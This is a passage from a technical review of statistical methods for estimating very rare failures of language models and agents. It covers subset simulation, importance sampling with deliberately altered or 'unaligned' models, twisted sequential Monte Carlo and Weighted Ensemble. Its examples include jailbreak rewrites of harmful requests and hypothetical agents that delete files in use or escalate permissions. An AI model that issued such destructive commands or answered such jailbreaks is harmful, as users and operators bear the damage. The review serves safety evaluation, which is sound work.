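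| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

The estimate also depends on the length of z. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, lengthening z from 100 numbers to 400 raised the estimate for Qwen3-14B from 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻³. The procedure doesn't require the 40 tokens to form a sentence, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same strange prompts, but, as Eshra and colleagues warn, they are not estimates of how often users will see a runaway answer.

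### When rounding makes severity jump or stay flat

Rounding each point to the nearest token divides the space of z into flat-sided cells, one for each sequence of 40 tokens. All vectors in a cell produce the same prompt, so with greedy decoding they also produce the same severity. When z crosses into the next cell, a token changes and the severity can jump.

The flat regions cause ties, which RARETRAP does not handle. In one test on Qwen3-14B, with 100 numbers in z, the first and second thresholds were both 275 tokens. Every answer in the second set already had at least 275 tokens, so about nine in ten must have had exactly 275. The formula multiplies by 0.1 for every level, even one that all the vectors pass, so the estimate would have been ten times too low. In the matching test for repetition, the threshold failed to rise at two levels, which would have made the estimate a hundred times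 too low. Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for either test.

Counting the share of vectors that actually pass each level, as GA-AMLS does, would correct the formula but would not help the search reach new prompts. A step that stays within the same cell uses a query on a prompt the model has already answered. A larger step can leave the cell, but all 40 tokens depend on the same z, so it may change many of them at once and lose whatever made the prompt promising.

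Jumps are common as well, because an answer that fails to stop usually continues to the tester's limit. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimate was 0.9% with a limit of 20,000 tokens and 1.5% with a limit of 100,000. Splitting can cope with such a jump if the prompts just below it lie near the prompts above it. The results for Claude suggest this holds for answer length, since prompts with fairly long answers led to prompts with endless ones. If prompts with endless answers were scattered among prompts with short answers, the thresholds would steer the search away from them.

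### Learning the score from examples

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) keeps subset simulation but replaces the hand-made severity measure with a learned score. A neural network, the encoder, turns each case into a vector. The score measures how close that vector is to known failures, for example by how far it lies along the line from the average normal case to the average failure. This provides intermediate levels for yes-or-no failures, such as deleting a file in use, which otherwise have none. However, most of the scores the paper tests require labelled failures, which are scarce.

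The first test of the method used images. A classifier had to recognise handwritten digits after small random changes to the picture, and its true error rate was measured on a million changed versions of each picture. Over 100 pictures, the true average was 0.403%. The five best learned scores gave estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, while subset simulation with a conventional score gave 0.964%. The learned scores' average estimation error was roughly 400 to 500 times smaller than the conventional score's. But they used 660,000 to 715,000 queries per picture, about two-thirds of the number that direct Monte Carlo used to find the true rate. The test also didn't cover rare failures, since the error rate was about 0.4%.

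The language-model test concerned jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. One model repeatedly rewrote harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them, and a third model, Llama Guard, judged the answers. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard's activations as the vectors. The best score was simply the position along the direction in which these vectors varied most. Since a high score does not always mean a jailbreak, they corrected the result with Bayes' rule:

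P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × P(jailbreak | high score) / P(high score | jailbreak)

They measured the two conditional probabilities on labelled data. The estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average, but those reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger.

The failures in this test were also rare largely by assumption. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, and Wang and colleagues multiplied this rate by the share of users they assumed to be attackers, such as one in 1,000. They could have estimated the same figure without splitting. If 10% of attacks succeed, about 900 attacks are enough to measure that rate to within 10% of its true value, and it can then be multiplied by the assumed share of attackers. The test therefore does not show that a learned score can find failures that are rare in themselves.

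The scores also did not transfer reliably from images to jailbreaks. The one with the lowest error on images gave jailbreak estimates about 40 times too high on average. Another score that did well on images, which adjusts distances for how much the vectors vary in each direction, was off by 57%. In the jailbreak data, 56 of the 64 dimensions were almost entirely noise, and this adjustment magnified them. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack, the best score still worked, but the old correction left an error of about 42%. Remeasuring the correction on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%.

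Under its assumptions, SCARCE also guarantees at least a 95% chance that its estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, and underestimation is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release an agent.

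## Importance sampling from an altered model or test set

Importance sampling can also work directly with text. A developer can alter the language model so that it fails more often, or alter the test questions so that they provoke more failures. Wu and Hilton did the second with gradients, for tiny models and single output tokens. Both approaches work only if the weights that correct for the alteration don't vary too widely.

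### The weight of a run

Suppose a developer has two copies of the model that tidies the build cache: the original, and a copy altered to delete the wrong file more often. The altered copy writes every token. The original only scores the result: it reads the same text, and the software records the probability it would have given each token. The weight of the run is

w = ∏ P(token | text so far) / q(token | text so far)

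where P is the original model, q is the altered one, and the product covers every token the model wrote. Say the original gives the first token of the wrong file name a probability of 0.0001, the altered copy gives it 0.1, and the two agree everywhere else. A run that deletes the wrong file then has a weight of 0.001. About 90 of 900 runs will do so, and the estimate is 90 × 0.001 / 900, or 10⁻⁴.

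For a model that reasons before it answers, the product includes the reasoning tokens. Angell and colleagues point out that this holds even if the judge reads only the final answer.

For programs that act in an environment, *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the usual weight, which contains only action probabilities. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel only if, given the same record so far, each possible response is as likely with the altered model as with the original.

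A careless test can easily break this condition. Suppose many runs share one build cache, and the altered agent deletes the wrong file in every second run. The other runs will soon be working with a damaged cache, which the original agent would almost never encounter. Giving each run a fresh copy of the environment prevents this. If the altered model runs more slowly, web services may also time out more often. And if a second agent in the test runs on the same altered model, its messages are no longer part of an unchanged environment, so its tokens need their own ratios.

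### Why long runs are hard

The altered copy will rarely assign the same probabilities as the original to all the harmless tokens. Suppose the log ratio of the two models' probabilities at each token has a standard deviation σ of 0.1, so the probabilities typically differ by about 10%. If the log ratios are roughly independent and normal, the log weight of a run of T tokens is roughly normal with variance Tσ². The weights average 1 under the altered model, so the log weight must have mean −Tσ²/2.

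The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is exp(−Tσ²) times the actual sample size. For 1,000 tokens, that factor is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%, so a million runs give an effective sample size of about 45.

| Standard deviation of the log ratio per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
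|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The lost runs are still in the sample, but their weights are tiny. At 1,000 tokens and σ = 0.1, the median weight is 1/150 of the average, and about one run in 1,300 supplies half of the total. A small sample will probably contain few or none of these high-weight runs, which makes its estimate too low. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves an extreme version of this, in which the estimate converges to zero as runs get longer, although it remains unbiased.

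That work comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers use records of one decision-making program to predict how well another would do. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews the problem and notes that when there are many possible states, no method avoids the exponential growth without further assumptions. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) shows that the number of runs needed can still double with every added step even after dividing by the sum of the weights, a popular way to steady such estimates.

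For a failure probability, however, only the weights of failing runs matter. Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. In slightly rearranged form, their result is

relative standard error = √(((1 + D)/r − 1)/N)

Here r is the share of runs that fail under the altered model, and D is the variance of the weights among failing runs divided by the square of their mean. If half of all runs fail and every failing run has the same weight, 100 runs give a relative error of 10%. If half fail but the log weights of the failing runs have a variance of 10, as in the 1,000-token example, the same precision takes 4.4 million runs. Direct Monte Carlo would need 100 million runs when p is 10⁻⁶, so the altered model still helps. When p is 10⁻⁴, direct Monte Carlo needs only 1 million runs and is more efficient.

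The variance is a harsh measure, since a few enormous weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, put the critical number of runs at about exp(K). For a failure probability, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here means the average, over failures of the original model, of

ln(probability of the run among the original's failures / probability of the run under the altered model)

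*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that averaging logarithms dampens the largest weights, so exp(K) can be far below the number of runs that the variance suggests. In the example, exp(K) is about 300. With far fewer runs, the estimate almost always falls below p, and even 300 runs are not enough for a good estimate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logarithm of the number of runs must exceed K by a margin that is large compared with the spread of the log weights. In the example, a margin of two standard deviations multiplies the 300 runs by about 560.

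### Failures that the altered model misses

Yang and colleagues call a failing run under-covered if the altered model gives it too little probability compared with the original, which makes the run's weight unusually large. This can happen even when the altered model fails all the time.

Suppose the cleaning agent can delete the file in use either by naming it in a command or by writing a script with a pattern that happens to match it. Under the original model, each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so p is 10⁻⁶. The altered model names the file in a command in half of its runs. But it also uses single commands instead of scripts more often than the original does, and its probability of writing the faulty script is only 5 × 10⁻⁸. A failure by command then has a weight of 10⁻⁶, and a failure by script has a weight of 10.

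A thousand runs will contain about 500 failures by command and, almost certainly, none by script. The estimate is then 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, with a reported error of about 3%. All the observed failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is as high as possible, and repeating the test gives the same answer. The script turns up once in 20 million runs. If it appears among a thousand, the estimate jumps to 0.01, which is 10,000 times too high. These rare jumps make the true variance five times that of direct Monte Carlo.

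Beh and colleagues prove exactly when such an estimate can be trusted, in the limit of many runs. The weights of the failures found in N runs should add up to about Np. The estimate converges to p if and only if the weight of a typical failure of the original model is negligible compared with Np. For a thousand runs, Np is 0.001, but half of the original model's failures have a weight of 10, which is 10,000 times as large.

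Checking the condition requires failures of the original model, which the developer lacks. But even one would help. If an incident report contains the full text of a real failure, the developer can compute that run's weight, and a huge weight shows that the altered model undersamples this kind of failure.

Defensive mixing, a common safeguard, draws a fixed share of the runs from the original model. If that share is one tenth, no run can have a weight above 10, and the variance can be at most about ten times that of direct Monte Carlo. But defensive mixing does little to find failures that the altered model misses. In the example, the faulty script would still appear only once in about 10 million runs.

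### Shifting a model's activations

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to obtain the risk estimates given earlier for reworded requests. They made the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more common. A stronger shift produces harmful answers more often but moves the model further from the original, which makes the importance weights vary more.

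Two further settings keep the altered model close to the original. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. Unlike mixing whole runs, this caps the ratio only for each token, and the caps multiply. If the original's share is one tenth, a run of 100 tokens could in principle have a weight of 10¹⁰⁰. The second setting switches to the original model after a set number of tokens, and every ratio after that is 1. This handles long answers well if the opening determines whether the answer will be harmful. For an agent that goes wrong at its 5,000th token, the altered model would have to stay in use until then, or be switched in just before.

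The team chose the three settings with the cross-entropy method, which looks within a family of proposals for the one with the smallest K, and so the smallest critical sample size. K can't be computed directly, so the method compares proposals using the failures observed so far. It weights each failure and picks the proposal that would have made the weighted collection most probable. The team did this on a tenth of the requests and used the resulting settings for all of them.

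On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct ones. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct Monte Carlo. Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have about a 5% chance of containing even one failure that rare. They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts in reply to innocent questions. There, the method's advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

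The evidence is weakest for very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. The lowest nonzero failure rate that can be estimated from 10,000 direct samples is 10⁻⁴, and at that rate they contain only one failure on average. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. The paper contains estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but no independent evidence supports them. The high estimates have better support. For each request in a subset of 100, the team took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and sampled 100 answers directly. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests.

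All of this work concerned single answers from models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues also gave the importance weight for conversations of several turns, with a simulated user in place of the environment, but did not test it.

### Training the altered model

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model until the event becomes common, instead of applying a single shift to the activations. They call this method Iterative Unalignment. Training changes the next-token probabilities after every possible text, and it can coordinate these changes in ways that a fixed shift cannot.

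A label for whether a run failed gives no training signal while no run fails. The method therefore uses a surrogate, a differentiable score that is informative on ordinary runs and need not define the failure. Suppose the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command. The surrogate could be the probability of issuing the command, since every such failure includes it. Many high-scoring runs will then lack the permissions and count as harmless, which wastes samples. A surrogate that gives some real failures low scores is worse, because training moves the model away from those failures and they are sampled too rarely.

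A second term in the training objective penalises the copy for drifting from the original, comparing the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step of each run. If the penalty is too weak, the copy produces the event in only a few easy ways, and if it is too strong, the event stays rare. The method therefore increases the penalty whenever the effective sample size, as a share of the number of runs, falls below a target. The target is 0.5% across all runs until a tenth of them contain the event, and then 10% among only the runs with the event. Training stops after 300 rounds of 128 runs each, and the estimate comes from fresh runs of the finished copy.

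The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most tests, the event was that a given token appeared somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The true probabilities of these events are measurable, though the events are not failures in the ordinary sense. Each run provides the token's probability at every step, even if the token never appears. Summing these probabilities within each run and averaging the sums over about a million runs gives the event's probability. For the rarest Gemma-2 event, with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, this reference value had a relative standard error of 1.3%.

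Yang and colleagues asked how many runs each method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs, the trained copy typically needed about 1,100 runs and direct Monte Carlo 92 million. Including training, which took most of the computing time, the trained copy took about 37 minutes on one processor, while direct Monte Carlo took 25 days. Across output lengths of 10, 30 and 50 tokens, the average reduction in computing time for events this rare was more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy they plotted.

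The same team also tried a cross-entropy method that trains on the highest-scoring runs and weights them. It barely made the events more common. A token with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ appeared once in 64,000 runs, as often as expected from the original model.

The estimates can still be far off. With 128 runs per estimate, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 Small events below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 15. That error is larger than the training targets suggest. If 30% of runs contained the event and the effective sample size were 10% of the runs with the event, the relative standard error would be about 50%. The likely explanation is that the copy under-covers some ways of producing the event and the training batches did not reveal this. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size cannot show that the copy covers ways of producing the event that nobody has observed.

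Performance also dropped as the tests grew harder. At 10 tokens, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many runs as GPT-2 Small. When the event required three particular words in any order, the method cut computing time by a factor of 11 in the rarest of five cases, which had a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, but direct Monte Carlo took less time in the other four.

The single-token tests show that a trained copy can reach probabilities of 10⁻⁹ in short texts when the surrogate is good. The surrogate in these tests was the average log probability of the token that defined the event, so it guided the search well from the start. Nobody has an equally good surrogate for "deletes a file that another team needs", and an agent's run may be a hundred times longer than 50 tokens.

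### Changing the questions instead

The third approach alters the test set instead of the model. Kim and colleagues wrote test questions from nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions that vary the names, numbers and fractions. In one question, a juggler has 168 balls, half are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The model must say how many blue golf balls there are. The team tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They collected between 4 and 24 answers to each question and counted a failure when the majority was wrong.

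Failures clustered on particular values. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on the juggling template involved the fraction 2/7. About the same share of Gemini's failures on another template came from questions that required multiplying 35 by 43.

The cross-entropy method starts with every value in every slot equally likely, draws a batch of questions, and keeps the ones the model fails. It then moves each slot's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the weighted frequencies among those failures. After ten rounds, questions about 2/7 are common. Kim and colleagues then mix the resulting distribution with 10% to 50% of the original, draw the final questions, and weight each by its original probability divided by its new one.

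This weight is well suited to long runs because only the handful of slots contribute to it, however long the answer is. The model generates its tokens with their usual probabilities, so their ratios are all 1, and so are the environment's. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar scheme for a robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs. If the test changes only the starting situation, one ratio is enough, but if it changes the situation at every step, the ratios multiply along the run as they do for tokens.

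The savings ranged from nothing to a factor of 156, and most exceeded 2. The largest was Gemini's on the multiplication template, and it depended on voting over many answers per question. The method saved almost nothing with 4 answers, a factor of 2.75 with 8, and a factor of 156 with 16. Voting filters out occasional slips, so the remaining failures are concentrated on questions the model reliably gets wrong. Kim and colleagues expect smaller gains without voting, which would apply to most agents because they act on their first answer.

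The failure rates in the study ran from roughly 0.03% to 2.6%, all well above the one in 100,000 suggested by the title, and the efficiency results leave out combinations of model and template with too few failures. The method keeps the slots' old probabilities when a batch contains no failures, so if failures are rare enough, the probabilities never change and the method amounts to direct Monte Carlo. For combinations with no failures, the paper gives an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate, which is what a million failure-free direct runs provide at the confidence level used. To save computation, the team drew answers from a stored pool of 16 to 40 per question, so a wrong answer too rare to enter the pool could not occur in the test.

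Changing the mix of test inputs cannot raise the failure rate above the rate on the riskiest inputs. If an agent fails with probability 10⁻⁶ on every input, every mix gives the same failure rate. If one input in a thousand carries all the risk, and the agent fails on it once in a thousand runs, a perfect mix reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 1,000. The other factor of 1,000 comes from the randomness of token sampling, and only an altered model, or some other method that acts during the run, can reduce it. A developer could change both the test set and the model by multiplying their importance weights.

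### What each method requires

| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's activations | The model's weights | The test questions |
| Access to the model | Internal activations and token probabilities | Trainable weights and token probabilities | Ability to ask questions and check answers |
| Needed in advance | Examples of the behaviour, and some failures to choose the settings | A differentiable surrogate | Questions with adjustable parts, and some failures in the first rounds |
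| Rarest probability checked | About 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁹ | About 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Customers of a commercial service that hides its token probabilities can use only the third of these. The model's developer can use all three, but the first and third need example failures to learn from, and ordinary sampling will not find them at a failure rate of 10⁻⁷. Iterative Unalignment uses a surrogate instead, which someone has to design for each kind of failure. Methods that resample partial runs, such as the one in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need no altered model, but they do need a score for unfinished text.

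## Sequential Monte Carlo and splitting over token sequences

Importance sampling changes what the model writes, whereas sequential Monte Carlo and splitting leave the model alone and change which unfinished texts it continues. They extend many partial texts in parallel, copying those that look likely to end in the failure and dropping others. Eshra and colleagues applied the idea to whole prompts, but it also works while the model is still writing its answer. For an agent, each copy of the text also needs its own copy of the environment.

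### Extending, weighting and resampling

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapted a general form of the method to language models. The algorithm uses the original model P, a proposal q that generates the tokens, and a twist ψ, a function that gives every partial text a positive score. The proposal can be P itself. For N texts of T tokens, the algorithm runs as follows.

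1. Start with N copies of the prompt, each with a twist of 1.
2. Extend every text by one token from q.
3. Give every text the weight

   P(token | old text) / q(token | old text) × ψ(new text) / ψ(old text)

4. Record the average weight. Then draw N texts from the population, allowing repeats, with probabilities proportional to their weights. These form the new population.
5. Return to step 2 until the texts are complete. At the last token, use 1(failure), which is 1 for a failing text and 0 for any other, in place of ψ(new text).

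The product of the T average weights estimates p. Along each text, every twist multiplies the weight at one token and divides it at the next, so the twists cancel and only the test for failure remains. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any positive twist, as long as the proposal can produce every failing text. A poor twist increases the variance of the estimate. If no text in the last population fails, the estimate is zero.

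Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a risky step, such as listing another team's files, and these texts fail with probability 10⁻³. The other texts never fail, so the overall failure probability p is 10⁻⁶. In 2,000 direct samples, about two texts contain the risky step, and the chance of seeing a failure is about 0.2%.

The original model could instead write the same 2,000 texts, with one resampling step after the risky turn that uses a twist of 1,000 for risky texts and 1 for the rest. The two risky texts then have a total weight of 2,000 and the others 1,998, so the average weight is 1.999. About half of the new population, or 1,000 texts, are copies of the two risky texts, and they produce one failure on average. That failure has a final weight of 1/1,000, so the average final weight across all 2,000 texts is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The estimated failure probability is 1.999 × 5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻⁶.

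The size of the twist matters as well as its direction. With a twist of 10 instead of 1,000, only about 20 of the 2,000 new texts would be risky, and the expected number of failures would drop from 1 to 0.02.

Each round of resampling adds randomness. Zhao and colleagues note that the user can wait to resample until the effective sample size gets low, and multiply the weights in between. A user who never resamples is doing ordinary importance sampling.

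### The ideal twist

The best possible twist is the value function, written v here because q stands for the proposal. With v as the twist, the population at every token has the same distribution as the beginnings of real failures. For any twist, Zhao and colleagues also derive the proposal that makes the next weight vary least:

q(token | text) ∝ P(token | text) × ψ(text + token)

This formula needs a twist for every token in the vocabulary. A neural network can output them all in one pass, as a language model does with its probabilities. The last token is harder because the test for failure may be a separate grader, which would have to evaluate tens of thousands of candidate texts. For that token, the method uses an approximation in the proposal and corrects for it in the weights.

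If the twist is v and the proposal follows this formula, the first weight is p and every later weight is 1, so a single sampled text gives p exactly. However, v for the bare prompt is p itself, so using this twist requires already knowing the quantity being estimated. The perfect drift of a diffusion has the same problem.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a check on the quality of a learned twist. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so averaging ln(estimate) over many repetitions gives a lower bound on ln p. A developer who has one genuine failure from the original model on the same prompt can place it in the population and keep it through every resampling. The average logarithm is then an upper bound on ln p. The gap between the two bounds limits how much the sampled texts can differ from real failures. For yes-or-no failures, however, a single estimate of zero makes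 the lower bound minus infinity, so the check works only once the method finds failures reliably.

### Learning a twist without failures to learn from

Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively, raising its value on the beginnings of texts that have the property of interest and lowering it on beginnings that the current sampler produces. This works when there are many examples of the property, but a rare failure has few. At p = 10⁻⁶, collecting 1,000 failing texts takes about a billion ordinary runs, and those runs would already estimate p to within about 3%.

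Some physical processes are reversible, meaning that their typical behaviour is equally probable in either direction of time. *Foresight* (2026) uses this property to obtain examples of paths to a rare state. It starts simulations in the rare state, lets them relax towards typical states, and reverses the recorded paths. It then trains a classifier to distinguish states that have been relaxing for s steps from typical states. Up to a constant, the ideal classifier's output is the logarithm of the value function with s steps left. This method does not carry over to language models, because they generate text only by appending tokens, which is not a reversible process.

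Rising levels can also supply examples if the failure has degrees, such as a toxicity score above some threshold. The developer starts with a threshold that ordinary texts pass fairly often and trains a twist on those that pass. The twisted sampler then produces texts that pass a higher threshold, and these serve as examples for the next twist. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) combines adaptive levels with twists. Any such scheme relies on milder cases to guide the sampler towards severe ones. If the worst texts begin quite differently from the mildly toxic ones, each round of training steers the sampler further from the worst texts.

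### Weighted Ensemble

Two months later, the same team and another colleague published a method that requires no training. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* uses a technique that Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Each partial text, called a walker, has a weight equal to the share of probability it represents. N walkers start from the prompt, each with weight 1/N. At a series of checkpoints, the method does three things.

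1. **Propagation.** The original model extends every walker to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. **Binning.** The method groups walkers that seem to have similar prospects. Early in the text, it clusters them by the model's internal activations. From a chosen checkpoint on, it groups them by the score that defines the failure, such as toxicity, because the text then contains enough for the score to be informative.
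3. **Resampling.** Every occupied bin receives about the same number of new walkers. The method draws them from the bin's old walkers, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among them.

At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the walkers that failed.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins because resampling preserves each walker's expected weight. When a bin of total weight W is resampled into n new walkers, each draw picks a given walker of weight w with probability w/W, so that walker gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the copies have a total weight of w on average.

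In the earlier example, a bin that contains only the risky texts has a total weight of about 10⁻³. Moving 1,000 of the 2,000 walkers into it gives each a weight of about 10⁻⁶. About one of them fails, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁶. The chance of seeing at least one failure rises from 0.2% to about 55%. Most misses happen because either no walker takes the risky turn, which happens 14% of the time, or none of the 1,000 copies fails.

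The bins only have to separate texts with different chances of failure and, unlike a twist, need no particular scale. If the score does not distinguish risky texts from harmless ones, one text in 1,000 is risky in every bin. Resampling then leaves about two risky walkers among the 2,000, so the gain is lost.

### The two sources of variance

For large N, the paper proves that

N × variance ≈ Σ (π²/α) × (U + V)

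The sum runs over all bins at all checkpoints, including the start, where all walkers share one bin. π is the probability that an ordinary partial text falls in the bin, and α is the share of walkers the bin receives.

U comes from propagation. It is the variance of v at the next checkpoint for a given text, averaged over the texts in the bin, so it is large if a few more tokens can greatly change a text's chance of failing. V comes from resampling. It is the variance of v among texts in the same bin, so it is zero if they all have the same chance of failing, which is also the condition for the ideal score in adaptive splitting.

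In the example, the risky turn contributes 10⁻⁹ through U. The risky bin contributes (10⁻³)²/0.5 × 10⁻³, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, and V is zero because the bins are pure. N times the variance is therefore 3 × 10⁻⁹, compared with p(1 − p), or about 10⁻⁶, for direct Monte Carlo, so Weighted Ensemble needs about 330 times fewer texts. A relative error of 10% takes 300,000 walkers instead of 100 million. With a single mixed bin, the total is slightly above 10⁻⁶, and the method does slightly worse than direct sampling.

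### Measured gains

The measured gains are much smaller than in this idealised case. One test estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, continues a story about a girl and an old cabinet with text that a classifier rates as highly toxic. The probability estimated from about a million direct samples was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each estimate in the comparison used 14,336 samples. The table's first row and the gains in its last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

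| Method | Estimates of zero | Average estimate | Gain over direct Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 84% | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 91% | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 6% | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 3, latest token | 9% | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 3 and final layer, latest token | 6% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
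| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4, average over all tokens | 3% | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13% | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' activation shift | 11% | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.63 |

A gain of 2 means that direct Monte Carlo needs twice as many samples for the same variance. The best version of Weighted Ensemble needs half as many samples as direct Monte Carlo, while both methods with a learned proposal need more. Random bins do worst. Late in a story, when the outcome is nearly settled, one round of resampling among texts heading for different outcomes can add as much variance as direct Monte Carlo has in total, and the method resamples many times.

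The improvement looks larger in the column of zeros. The best version found at least one toxic story in 97% of its attempts, compared with 16% for direct sampling. But its estimates still had a standard deviation of 160% of the true probability, compared with about 240% for direct sampling. Estimates can vary widely even when most attempts find a toxic story, because the stories can have very different weights.

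The paper stresses that the averages for its better versions fall within 1% to 4% of the reference. Agreement this close is partly luck, because the average of 40 estimates with that much spread has a standard error of about 25%. The reference is also uncertain by about 28%, since it is based on about 13 toxic stories.

A second test used Llama-3.1-8B and requests that the model should refuse, with 1,024 answers per estimate and five repetitions. For a request about illegal goods, direct sampling gave a reference value of 0.25%. Weighted Ensemble gave 0.31% on average with a spread of 0.07 percentage points, less than half the 0.16 points expected from direct sampling. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero. Weighted Ensemble's spread was 0.52 points for disinformation (2.6%) and 0.76 points for hate (3.8%), compared with about 0.50 and 0.60 expected from direct sampling. In those two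 cases, it beat the methods with a learned proposal but not direct sampling. None of these events is rare enough to need a special method, and five repetitions give only a rough measure of spread.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. All its texts come from the original model, so the developer can apply the new definition to the stored walkers and add up their weights again. In another story test, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The stored walkers from the version with layer 4 gave an estimate of 2.85 × 10⁻⁴, while the stored texts from twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ because its proposal had concentrated on texts that met the old definition.

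These gains require access to the model's activations. A customer without access can bin by the failure score alone. The estimate is still unbiased, but in the story test this approach needed more samples than direct Monte Carlo.

### Rewriting whole texts

Dorman and colleagues work with complete texts instead of partial ones. They take a method from chemistry called transition path sampling, which performs a random walk through finished texts. At each step, it cuts the current text at a random point, has a model write a new ending, and then either accepts the new text or keeps the old one. The walk favours texts with unusual values of some measured quantity φ by aiming for the distribution

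P_λ(text) ∝ P(text) × exp(−λφ(text))

The constant λ sets how strongly the walk favours low values of φ, and a negative λ favours high ones. If the original model generates the new endings and all texts have the same length, the token probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. The walk then accepts a change with probability min(1, exp(−λ × change in φ)).

To estimate a probability, Dorman and colleagues run walks at several values of λ and pool the texts. A text's weight in the pool is

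1 / Σ α_λ exp(−λφ(text)) / Z_λ

where the sum runs over the values of λ, α_λ is the share of texts from each, and Z_λ is the constant that makes P_λ sum to 1. Nobody knows these constants in advance, so the method solves for all of them together, using the pooled texts. The weight contains no token probabilities, which spares this method the long products of ratios that make importance sampling unstable. In exchange, successive texts resemble each other and carry less information than independent ones.

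They demonstrated the method on TinyStories-8M, an even smaller story model. The two quantities were the automated readability index, which measures how hard a text is to read, and the log probability of the text. Both vary smoothly enough to guide a walk. Yang and colleagues point out that the study's reference values came from direct sampling, which leaves the estimates for the rarest texts unchecked.

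Yang and colleagues then tried the method on events whose probabilities they had verified. It never produced events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with an informative score to guide it. They attribute this to the small, local changes from one text to the next, which make an isolated group of failing texts hard to find.

This would be worse for an agent's run. Suppose a run has 1,000 tokens and the failure depends on a mistaken note at token 50. Only one cut in 20 falls early enough to introduce the mistake, and such a cut discards almost the whole run, including any later steps that had brought it closer to the failure. Once the walk finds a failing run, most cuts keep the mistaken note, so the walk may spend a long time on variations of one failure and miss the others.

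### What particle methods can guarantee

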